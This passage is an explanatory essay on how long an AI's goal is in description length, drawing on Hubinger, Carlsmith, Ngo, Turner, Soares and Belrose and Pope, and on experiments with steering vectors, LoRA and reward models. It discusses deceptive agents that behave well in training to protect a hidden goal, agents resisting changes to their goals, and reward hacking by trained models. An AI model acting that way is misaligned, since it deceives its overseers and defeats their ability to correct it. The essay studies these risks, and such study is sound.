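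The commenter rif a. sauros objects that intelligent agents also represent things that simpler ones can't. A mouse has no representation of calculus, so a person's can't be a more compressed version of it. A dog also seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, and a person more complex ones than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, wants to prove theorems most people couldn't understand.

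Sunwillrise adds that a better ontology makes new goals of every length available, including very short ones, and sees no reason for this to favour the short ones overall. That is right if all the goals are equally likely, but if something selects strongly for short goals, the long ones make little difference. The examples from rif a. sauros are better evidence against Ngo because they concern goals that animals and people have, though evolution may shape goals differently from training.

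People give different accounts of how changes in belief affect human values. One commenter notes that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replies that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful God can change a person's values a lot. Ngo says his own mind often tries hard to simplify his moral goals, while sunwillrise reports appreciating the details more after every major change of beliefs.

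### Speed, structure and keeping a goal

In a follow-up, Ngo accepts that compressing knowledge too much makes it hard to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, but working it out each time would be far too slow. People and language models therefore store many facts they could in theory derive, and Ngo expects a superintelligence to do so too. It would store its compressed representations in addition to these facts, and they might even increase the total it has to store. He says this makes his original premise about compression much less plausible.

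Ngo instead claims that intelligence makes an agent's representations more systematic, meaning that the agent arranges them in a hierarchy and could derive the lower levels from simple principles at the top. His example is a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still remembers the facts, which remain useful, but can now organize them and make better predictions about new animals. Ngo admits that he can't justify this claim rigorously.

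The revised claim partly supports the low estimate for paperclips, because an agent that stores useful concepts for speed may keep "paperclip" through many changes in its theory of physics. It gives less support to the idea that the agent's goal will become simple, since the ranger can go on caring about individual animals.

Ngo still thinks goals will become more systematic along with beliefs, for two reasons. The distinction between goals and beliefs is fuzzy, because wanting X is much like believing that X would be good. And an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently unless it has some principle for resolving the conflicts. An agent that optimizes hard will also look for unusual cases that don't fit its categories. If it decides each one arbitrarily, the descriptions of its concepts will become much longer, so it has a reason to look for a general rule. A thousand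 unrelated yes-or-no rulings could take a thousand bits, whereas the single rule "ignore neutrons" covers every isotope of carbon.

Ngo's strongest reservation is that an agent usually has a reason to prevent its goals from changing, since it would do less to achieve its current goals if they changed. He thinks AIs may give up some intelligence and capability to preserve their goals, however intelligent they become. He proposes treating the preservation of existing goals as a constraint as important as simplicity, but calls this only an intuition.

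### The length of the new goal and the cost of fidelity

When an agent moves from a world model W to a new one, W′, the goal it ends up with, G′, may be much shorter than a faithful translation of its old goal G. The length of G′ is K(G′|W′), which can be very small if the agent is free to adopt any nearby goal. The length of the faithful translation is K(G*|W′), where G* is the goal that scores the world as G was supposed to. In the air example, "gas" might take 20 bits and the faithful translation over 100.

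A rule that could translate any goal would put an upper limit on the second quantity. The new goal could consist of the old model, the old goal and the rule, so

K(G*|W′) ≤ K(W|W′) + K(G|W) + c,

where c is the length of the rule, plus a few bits to join the parts. For a goal of 40 bits, the other two terms decide how large the limit is. K(W|W′) is small if the new model contains the old one as an approximation, as nuclear physics contains much of chemistry. It could be very large if the old model was simply wrong, as with the flat earth. If the agent keeps a copy of its old model, it needs only enough bits to find the copy.

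One commenter suggested letting an agent build any models but requiring it to assign value only in terms of its original concepts. This keeps W available, but the agent still needs a good rule for translating what it learns back into those concepts. The atomic agent had its original concepts but no such rule. If a general rule existed, it would add the same number of bits to every goal, even if that number were several thousand, so preserving the paperclip goal would take as many extra bits as preserving human values.

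A strong preference for short programs could make a faithful translation between concepts less likely. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* raises this possibility for a program that translates an AI's predictions about a diamond into human terms. A direct translator may have to be long because the predictor is so large and sophisticated, so a strict simplicity requirement could rule it out. The same could happen when training shapes the link between an agent's goal and its new concepts, unless an unfaithful link led to worse results during training.

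An agent that wanted to preserve its goal would have a reason to use the extra bits, but it would first have to notice that its goal no longer matched the world as intended. The atomic agent can't notice this, because everything it counts as diamond still fits its definition.

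## What trained neural networks show about pointing at a concept and maximizing it

Experiments on trained neural networks can test two parts of the dispute, though they can't yet measure K(G|W) for a goal like "maximize paperclips". They can measure how small a change makes a network act on a concept it already represents, and they can test whether the network's version of a concept still matches the intended target when an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest on it.

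### How small a change is enough

At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can change what the model writes by adding a fixed list of the same length, called a steering vector, to these activations. Early work used steering vectors to adjust the sentiment of a model's answers, for example. More recent experiments use them to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

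In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated this training on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and varied how freely the training could change it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds a simple correction to each weight matrix. At rank one, the correction is the product of two lists of numbers, and higher ranks add more such products. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had another language model judge the answers.

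| Training method | Share of answers both coherent and misaligned |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All parameters | About 0.3% |

The most restricted method had the broadest effect. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the model already contains a direction for something like a malicious character, and that strengthening it makes insecure code more likely. On their account, training that can change very little strengthens this direction, while training that can change more produces a narrow solution that affects only code. They detected the direction in the base model, before any training on insecure code. When they added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.8 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

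The low estimate for paperclips would lead us to expect roughly this, since reusing a concept the network already has takes fewer new parameters than building something from scratch. But the pattern isn't general. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no peak at rank one. Training on harmful medical advice, which Edward Turner and colleagues had also done in 2025, produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers even when every parameter could change. Steering the model away from the malicious direction during that training raised the rate from about 24 to 50 per cent, so the model could evidently become broadly misaligned in some other way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related result in small artificial worlds, where a single direction could induce a behaviour but only partly reverse it.

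A rank-one correction is also far from short. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, it has at least three million numbers of its own, according to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. At 16 bits each, that is 48 million bits. Their own method, TinyLoRA, needs far fewer. It breaks each weight matrix A into its main components and keeps the two largest, then changes how strongly they combine:

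A′ = A + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from A, and P₁, P₂ and so on are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which all the layers can share.

Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. In a separate comparison by Morris and colleagues, the model already scored 88 per cent on the same problems before this training, so the size of the gain depends on the details of the test. The average over six sets of problems, most of them harder, is more informative. It rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 numbers and 53.2 with 196, while training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2.

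These 208 bits are close to a measurement of conditional description length. Everything else in the formula comes from the network or a random number generator, so a complete description of the change needs only the 208 bits, the generator's starting value and a fixed program for TinyLoRA. The change has no meaning without the network it applies to, just as a pointer has no meaning without its world model.

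It is less clear what the 208 bits specify. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge needed for the problems, and that only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. The method worked best with reinforcement learning, where the model tries each problem several times and learns only whether each answer was right, so each attempt provides at most one bit of useful information. A worked example contains many more bits, most of them irrelevant to getting the answer right, and training on such examples reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers. Larger models needed smaller changes, which suggests that redirecting a network may take fewer bits as its world model improves. However, all the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models.

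Results with steering vectors are similar. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained vectors improved mathematical performance almost as much as full training for nearly every combination of model and dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that steering is usually enough when the model already "knows" how to solve the task, though it assumes from the start that a vector can only amplify features the network has. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a single vector reproduced everything a model had learned from LoRA training in each of the settings tested. The evidence is more mixed in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), where vectors extracted from a LoRA correction matched its performance when added at early layers, but their results varied more and generalized less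 well.

### Converting a direction into bits

Suppose a network has 5,120 activations at each layer. A direction is then a list of 5,120 numbers, which takes 81,920 bits at 16 bits per number. This is about 2,000 times the 40-bit estimate for the paperclip goal.

The address can be much shorter if a list of directions already exists. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find a large dictionary of directions so that each activation the first network produces is roughly the sum of a few of them. Selecting one of 34 million entries takes about 25 bits, but storing the dictionary takes 34 million × 81,920 bits, or about 2.8 trillion. The 25-bit figure assumes that W already includes this dictionary, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

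K(G|W) depends on the shortest program that can recover the direction from the network, so neither 25 nor 81,920 bits is its value. One candidate is a program that trains the autoencoder again, perhaps on text the network itself generates. It might fit in tens of thousands of bits, but it would need an enormous amount of computation. Another candidate, which needs less computation, takes the average activations for texts that involve the concept and subtracts those for texts that don't. Two sentences of 100 characters each, one about paperclips and one about something else, would add only 1,600 bits to this program.

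Two texts differ in more than one way, so a direction found from two sentences might represent metal objects or office work as much as paperclips. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages over 50 pairs of answers to find a direction for misalignment, and still warns that the result may also encode differences in content or style. More examples would narrow the direction down, but each would add several hundred bits.

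A direction is also specific to one network. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a single direction that separated misaligned from normal behaviour with 99.6 per cent accuracy, and the approach worked in four families of models. But a direction transferred from one architecture to another changed the second model's behaviour without giving specific control over misalignment. Each network seems to need its own address for a concept, as it would if two world models numbered their concepts differently.

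### What happens under stronger optimization

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered a model with a vector for misalignment. As they increased the vector's strength, the share of coherent harmful answers rose at first, then fell as the model's output degenerated. If the direction stood for an amount of misalignment, we might have expected more steering to keep producing more of it.

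*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a mathematical model that helps explain why. Let p(z) be the probability that the next token (a word or part of one) is z, let M(z) be how strongly the vector pushes towards z, and let α be the strength of the steering. Then

dp(z)/dα = p(z) × (M(z) − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Tokens that get a stronger push than average become more likely, which raises the average. A token's probability therefore starts to fall once M̄ has overtaken M(z), and in the end only the tokens with the strongest push of all keep gaining. On this model, enough steering towards paperclips would make a network print the same word over and over.

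Steering pushes a network in one direction without searching for anything. A system that searches for whatever gets the highest score from a learned model is closer to a maximizer. Language model developers often build such a system by training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then training the language model to score highly on it. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that the score can keep rising long after the answers have started to get worse, and that the gap between score and quality grows predictably. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a limitation of their study, which measured the true quality of the answers with another fixed reward model instead of with people.

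The usual explanation is that optimization leads to outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality. Using length this way works well on ordinary answers, but a language model trained against the reward model can produce answers far longer than any the reward model was trained on.

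Recent experiments show the same problem in different systems. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal reasoning whose answers became longer and fuller of citations and legal jargon as its reward rose. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Accuracy on a smaller test fell early, from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, although a standard measure of how far the model's output had moved from its starting point was still below 0.01. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model exploited this until training collapsed.

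An average success rate can also hide the failure. *CriticHack* (2026) tests robots in simulation, where a reward model evaluates images of the robot at work. The tasks depend on details such as which object has the right colour or where one object is relative to another. Further optimization made the robots succeed more often overall, but one kind of mistake about what the instruction meant became more common. The experimenters detected this by checking the simulator's state directly. This is the type of error that matters for a pointer, since a robot can get better at moving objects and worse at choosing the right one.

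Better reward models don't reliably solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. These consistently did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a language model was trained to maximize their scores. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

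However, an imperfect score can still lead to a good result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score equal to the true value plus a constant. This score is wrong for every answer but ranks them correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is always the best one. The result depends on whether the errors are largest for the options that optimization favours.

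A small calculation shows how rare such errors can be and still matter. Suppose an agent considers n random plans and picks the one with the highest score. Its readout gives the right number of paperclips for almost every plan, and this is never more than 100. For one plan in a million, it gives a score of 1,000 when the true number is zero. The probability that the agent picks one of these bad plans is

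1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

If one plan in a million makes no paperclips but scores higher on the readout than any plan that does, the chance that a search includes at least one such plan is 0.1 per cent for a thousand plans, 63 per cent for a million and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. A test on a thousand random plans would probably find nothing wrong with the readout, but an agent that searches widely enough will almost always choose a plan that makes no paperclips.

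A pointer good enough for ordinary use may therefore be much shorter than one that still picks out paperclips when it is maximized. As with the borderline cases, the goal needs the extra bits only if it has to match what people mean by "paperclip". The legal model successfully optimized its own score, and its wrong answers don't show that this score takes many bits to specify.

Reward models may also be less accurate than the concepts in a capable agent's world model. They learn from a limited number of human judgements, whereas an agent might learn about paperclips from vast amounts of text, images and experience, and would make worse predictions if its concept were badly wrong. This is a reason to expect fewer errors in the agent's concept, but a weaker reason to expect none in the extreme cases a maximizer would look for, because those are rare in any data.

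### Acting on a concept without ranking outcomes by it

None of the steering or fine-tuning experiments shows a network using a concept to rank the predicted outcomes of its plans, as a paperclip maximizer would have to. A language model steered towards paperclips might mention them in every answer without having any preference about whether real ones exist. A 208-bit change that improves a model's answers to mathematical problems doesn't give it a preference about how many correct answers exist either. These figures measure how few bits it can take to change a network's behaviour. Specifying an outcome-maximizing objective would still take extra bits for the readout and the adding-up rule, unless the network already had them for another purpose.

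Training in an environment where actions have consequences comes closer. The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed training an agent in such an environment to seek diamonds, without first defining a diamond in terms of the agent's world model. His proposal draws on shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations. The trainers would reward the agent in situations that involve diamonds to try to give it a diamond shard, which should survive as the agent becomes more capable.

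Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, replied that such an agent would probably end up pursuing something else. He first argued that an agent trained only on diamonds wouldn't become very intelligent. To change that, the trainers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for those tasks would encourage other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

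Even the tendencies related to diamonds might have the wrong target. Soares suggested that the agent could come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. The video-game agent that learned to go right instead of looking for the coin made this kind of mistake. "Near a diamond" and "a diamond exists" may take about the same number of bits to specify, so a preference for short goals would do little to help training choose the right one.

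Soares thought these differences would matter most when the agent reflected on its goals and tried to resolve conflicts between them. He compared this with human values that apply only in some situations: a person who couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one at a time could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about people they can, and the stronger feeling doesn't necessarily determine which they choose. Soares found nothing in Turner's proposal to show that an agent would settle on "maximize diamond" in particular after reflecting. He expected the best outcome by the agent's actual standards to be a universe full of something other than diamond.

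Soares also objected that Turner had changed the problem, since an agent that makes a decent amount of diamond but uses many resources for other things wouldn't count as a solution. The original challenge is to build a system that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, because we would then know how to direct an intelligent system at a target in general. Turner's approach could produce a useful diamond-seeking machine, and we still wouldn't know how to specify a diamond maximizer. No experiment has tested this disagreement at the relevant level of capability, which would require an agent that can reflect on its goals and act on its conclusions.

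### Whether a network has a goal to measure

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raise the more basic objection that a trained network may not have the separate goal component that Hubinger's analysis assumes. They use "goal realism" for the view that such internal goals are real causes of behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an agent learns many habits that apply in different situations, and that its "goal" is just a convenient description of the pattern. If they are right, K(G|W) may not measure anything inside the network.

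They give two main reasons. The first is that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separate reusable parts, so they see little reason to expect training to produce a general planner with a slot for the goal. The second is that real representations are fuzzy. Philosophers have asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since aiming at either would have led its ancestors to the same food. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer. By the same reasoning, there may be no fact about whether a network trained in a stationery factory values staples or microscopic paperclips.

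They also argue that an explicit goal might not matter much even if one existed. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate the risk of each leading to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, they expect it to choose something absurd, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because such a plan wouldn't have the simple features that the classifier has learned to associate with safety.

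This is also over-optimization, but the result is useless instead of dangerous. The example is convincing for a system that scores a plan's description. It is less convincing for an agent that predicts a plan's outcome and scores that, because a plan with an ordinary description could then get an extreme score. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether training produces agents of this second kind.

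One commenter on the essay defended the idea of internal goals by pointing out that people seem to have them, even if the brain has no goal slot, since some change to a person's brain would presumably make them coherently pursue different ends. An argument that AIs won't have such goals should explain why people are different. The same commenter partly sympathized with the objection, though, and doubted that the first AIs able to transform society would have internal goals hidden from their overseers. Another commenter asked whether Belrose and Pope expected AIs not to reason about consequences even when developers train them directly on tasks that require it.

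Belrose and Pope also say that training only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to encounter. A commenter replied with the example of birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. Evolution gave people motives that led them to have enough children in their ancestors' environment, but the same motives now lead them to have fewer. A description of past behaviour alone doesn't settle what an agent will do in a new situation, so it would be useful to know even roughly what the agent is aiming at.

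Perhaps the most relevant reply is that an agent has a goal to the extent that the goal compactly explains its behaviour, whether or not we can find the goal in any one part of the network. For example, we could describe a chess program's behaviour with a giant table of its moves in every position, but it is much shorter to say that the program is trying to win.

Vanessa Kosoy has defined a measure of this kind, which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarize. Let π be the agent's policy, u a utility function, and M a reference machine that determines which possible worlds the agent considers likely. The measure is

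g(π) = the largest value, over all u and M, of [the smallest K(π′) − K(u,M)],

where π′ ranges over all policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. The first term is the length of the simplest behaviour that serves the goal at least as well as the agent's own. The second is the length of the goal and the beliefs together. If the first is much larger, a short goal explains behaviour that nobody could describe briefly in any other way, and the agent counts as strongly goal-directed.

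A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees scores close to zero. The goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" is no shorter than the rule the thermostat follows, especially after adding the necessary beliefs about heaters, so the goal explains nothing extra. Random behaviour also scores close to zero, because no short goal requires it. AIXI has an infinite score, because its goal can be short but no program of any length can do exactly what it does.

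Kosoy's measure doesn't depend on a goal slot, so it avoids the main part of Belrose and Pope's objection. The exact length of the paperclip goal also matters less under this measure. If the simplest equally successful behaviour took a billion bits to describe, an agent would count as highly goal-directed whether the goal took 40 bits or 1,140.

But Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so the score can underrate agents in simple worlds. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, though it would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the agent's beliefs cover only chess, the first term is therefore small too, and even a brilliant player gets a low score. More generally, if a program can compute the expected utility of every policy, a planner that tries them all is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs it uses. High scores require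 beliefs so broad that no program can compute these expected utilities exactly.

Nobody can calculate the measure in practice either, because it requires searching all utility functions and machines. Xu and Rivera propose a substitute that compares two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose the policy's actions at random, and the other is to choose rewards at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for them. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is much more likely to come from the second process than from the first. They also use sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, to approximate a preference for simple goals. A world with ten states and four actions in each has 40 possible moves. Rewarding one move takes 22 bits, 6 to choose the move and 16 for the size of the reward, while giving all 40 their own rewards takes 640 bits.

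They tested the idea on thousands of such worlds. A simple classifier could often tell an optimal policy from a random one, mainly because optimal policies were less likely to stay in the same state and tended to keep more options open. It had much more trouble telling policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every move, and this second distinction is the one that corresponds to the length of the goal.

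Xu and Rivera then trained Llama-2 models to predict either every token of a text or just one random token. A classifier could distinguish the two types of model from their activations, even on a second set of mathematical problems, so the type of training leaves a detectable trace. But learning from one token at a time doesn't necessarily give a model a simple goal about the world, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a goal such as maximizing paperclips would also leave a trace.

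## What a difference of a few bits is worth

Suppose a trained network has a goal and can represent "maximize paperclips" in only 40 bits. This favours paperclips only over goals that take more bits. One important alternative is the training goal, which is whatever the designers are trying to get the network to do. If the network can refer to that in 40 bits too, the low figure gives no reason to expect paperclips instead.

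### When every goal is a short reference

Hubinger claims that a deceptive agent's goal has a fixed length, however complicated the training goal becomes. A deceptive agent behaves well during training to protect some other goal, so it has to know exactly what the designers want. Robert Kirk objects that its world model must therefore contain a full specification of the training goal, with a pointer to it that the agent can use in planning. An honest agent with the same world model could use that pointer as its goal.

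Suppose the specification takes a million bits, and everything else except the goal takes B bits. Both agents then need B + 1,000,000 bits, plus 40 for the deceptive agent's paperclip goal or perhaps 40 for the honest agent's pointer to the specification. The honest agent would be a million bits longer only if it stored the specification twice, once in its world model and once in its goal. Kirk thinks the honest agent may not need to plan as far ahead, in which case it might even be shorter.

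Carlsmith makes the same point by comparing "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", the Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty. A network may need many more parameters to represent wabi-sabi. But once it has learned both concepts, either goal could amount to "go for that", and he asks why one should be harder to point at than the other. He thinks training could reuse many of the parameters that already represent the concept.

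He also estimates how many parameters a network could save if it didn't need a complicated concept at all. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A goal that took one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model. But a deceptive agent couldn't really make even this saving if its designers reward honesty, because it would also have to understand honesty.

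The training goal can be simple, such as "get gold coins in this round". Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and his co-authors have said elsewhere that predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

### A wider choice of goals

One disadvantage of a reference to the training goal is that it must pick out exactly the right thing. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works if it sees its mother first but not if a person raised it. An AI could aim at whatever a certain computer stores, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. These may all agree until a training task separates them, and an agent with the wrong reference then does worse. Specifying one of 16 such references takes only four bits, but training has to find the right one.

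Almost any long-term goal gives a deceptive agent a reason to behave well during training, so training can produce such an agent with whichever of these goals has the shortest address. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the argument from simplicity. In his example, the training goal is number 12,634 in the model's list of concepts, and getting reward in the current round is number 35,364. If any suitable long-term goal is among the first hundred, its address takes at most 7 bits in binary, compared with about 14 for the training goal and 16 for reward in the current round.

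This reply doesn't favour paperclips in particular. If the concept of a paperclip is number 500,000, some other goal has the advantage. The reply also works only if some addresses are shorter than others. If the model has 2^50 concepts and gives them all 50-bit addresses, pointing at one of a million suitable goals still takes 50 bits, the same as if only one goal were suitable.

Training can still be likely to produce one of a set of goals if the set is large. Suppose there are 2^50 concepts, of which one in 1,024 would make a suitable long-term goal and only one matches the training goal. If training picked a concept at random, it would be 2^40 times as likely to pick a suitable long-term goal as the training goal. This argument depends on how many suitable goals there are, not on how simple each one is. Carlsmith warns against confusing the two, because training could easily produce some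 goal from a large set even if no goal in the set is simple.

### Fifty parameters or a factor of a quadrillion

Carlsmith uses the same figure of 2^50 concepts to argue that any advantage in address length is very small. With that many concepts, the average address needs at most 50 bits. Suppose each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest goal other than a deceptive agent's has an address of average length. Even if the deceptive agent's goal had an address of zero bits, that would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He expects the details of this calculation to be tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

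The same 50 bits can seem enormous, because under a simplicity prior, a program that is 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion (2^50) times as likely.

In Carlsmith's example of two concepts in a database, "pleasure" is number 15, which takes 4 bits in binary, and "wabi-sabi" is number 125,355, which takes 17. These figures leave out the bits that mark where each number ends. The 13-bit difference amounts to either 13 parameters or odds of 8,192 to 1.

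| Difference in length | Share of a trillion parameters, at one parameter per bit | Odds under a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | One in a trillion | 2 to 1 |
| 7 bits | About one in 143 billion | 128 to 1 |
| 13 bits | About one in 77 billion | 8,192 to 1 |
| 50 bits | One in 20 billion | About 1.1 quadrillion to 1 |

The two columns correspond to different accounts of why training would favour short goals. In the account Carlsmith finds most convincing, a shorter goal leaves an agent more parameters for other things that earn reward. He concludes that deceptive agents probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage this gives them may be very small, because fifty extra parameters would make almost no difference to a model with a trillion.

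Hubinger's argument depends on treating bits as odds. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger imagines that training selects a model with a probability that depends on its simplicity, an assumption Carlsmith doesn't take for granted. A commenter asked Hubinger how his views would change if training put two or four times as much pressure against deception. Hubinger answered that he didn't know, but that these factors correspond to only one or two bits, and he would be surprised if the difference between deceptive and honest models were that small in either direction.

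Evidence can overcome even very long odds. Suppose an agent that openly pursues paperclips has a 13-bit advantage over an honest one, but has only a 50% chance of passing each training task, while the honest agent always passes. Passing thirteen tasks would cancel the advantage. But a deceptive agent passes every task the honest one passes, so this kind of training would never change the odds between them. This is why a few bits could matter so much in Hubinger's argument.

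### Whether training resembles a simplicity prior

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. This procedure doesn't measure program length. It could still act like a simplicity prior if randomly chosen parameters usually gave simple functions, and if gradient descent found each successful function about as often as random sampling would.

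There is some evidence that random parameters favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment with a network whose inputs and output are all true or false. The experimenters chose the parameters at random many times and recorded which function each choice produced. The probability of a function f was roughly proportional to 2^-C(f), where C(f) is a measure of complexity based on a standard data compression method. The result didn't depend much on how they chose the random parameters.

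*Solomonoff induction* doubts that this shows a connection with the universal prior, which uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of C(f). Every method of prediction favours short descriptions in some language, so a preference of this general kind is no surprise. Carlsmith has a similar worry about the Levin bound, a theorem sometimes used to explain such results. It limits the probability of a function to

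P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c doesn't depend on f. He suspects the theorem is almost empty, since for any distribution we could give the most probable functions the shortest codes. He finds the experiments more informative because they use a measure of complexity that people chose for other reasons.

The evidence on gradient descent is mixed. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who estimated that gradient descent finds a particular solution about as often as random sampling would if it kept only networks that performed well. But he also cites an experiment that trained the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data. Some of the resulting models performed almost identically on new tasks, while others performed completely differently.

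In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) offer a partial explanation for conflicting results about random sampling. They trained small networks, in which every weight was either 1 or −1, to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. Since they couldn't try every combination of weights, they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many fit all the training images and how well those networks classified new ones.

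With 30 training images of digits, the most common accuracy among the networks that fit the data was 28.5 per cent in the base model, compared with 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. In most of the comparisons, gradient descent's advantage shrank as the training data grew.

This makes random sampling a better approximation to training when there is more data, at least in these small networks. But it doesn't show how much training favours one goal over another. A deceptive agent and an honest one would have the same accuracy on every test the designers can run, so comparing accuracies couldn't reveal a 13-bit preference for one over the other. Pakman and colleagues also note that the preference for simple functions depends on the type of network. Other researchers weakened this preference by changing the networks' settings, and the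 networks then did worse on new data.

A more theoretical result concerns weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that can run the same calculation repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision. He measures the total size of the weights in units of the smallest size a non-zero weight can have. The smallest total that can compute a function f approaches

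K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one.

This result is too coarse to detect differences of a few bits. For a function of a trillion bits, the formula gives about 25 billion units. Adding 50 bits increases this by only about 1.2 units, while an error of one part in a million would be 25,000 units. The theorem allows such an error as long as the proportional error keeps shrinking for longer functions.

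The theorem also concerns only the best possible network, not whether training finds it. Musat's preliminary results suggest that choosing weights at random doesn't reproduce the universal prior in these networks. If each weight is chosen independently and the network becomes extremely large, either small total weights become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produce any output.

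*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that calling a mathematical property "simplicity" can make a preference for it seem like a general principle of good reasoning. It argues that in deep learning such a preference is a specific assumption about which models are good, and that the choice of language is part of that assumption. So even if training favours short programs, we have to count bits in the language that training implicitly uses. A concept with a 40-bit address in a convenient list may have a very different length in that language.

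There may also be less reason to favour simple goals than simple beliefs. If the world contains simple patterns, a network biased towards simple explanations will often make better predictions. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't apply to goals unless some goals are objectively correct. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect of favouring simple explanations, much as some people prefer a simple morality without believing that any morality is true.

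### The length of the whole model

A simplicity prior applies to the whole model, so a short goal is an advantage only if it makes the whole model shorter. Let A and B be two agents that succeed in training. The odds in favour of A are

2^(L(B) − L(A)),

where L is the total length of an agent's world model, optimization procedure and goal.

Suppose A is a deceptive agent whose goal is 13 bits shorter than B's. If A also needs 40 extra bits to work out when to deceive its designers, it is 27 bits longer than B, and the odds are about 134 million to 1 against A. Hubinger thinks A can work this out each time it runs without storing anything extra. Even a few extra bits would matter on his account, so this assumption needs to hold almost exactly.

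The shortest successful model might not have a separate goal. The experiments with random parameters measured the complexity of everything a network does in response to its inputs, whether or not it was planning. A set of habits that passes every training task could be shorter than a planner with a short goal, or longer if the tasks are varied enough. We can't tell which is shorter by counting the bits in the goal.

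### Swapping the outcomes in a short goal

Even a likely goal might be harmless if it gave the agent little reason to seek resources or resist being turned off. Alex Turner argues against the hope that short goals are usually like this and that dangerous goals need long, unusual specifications.

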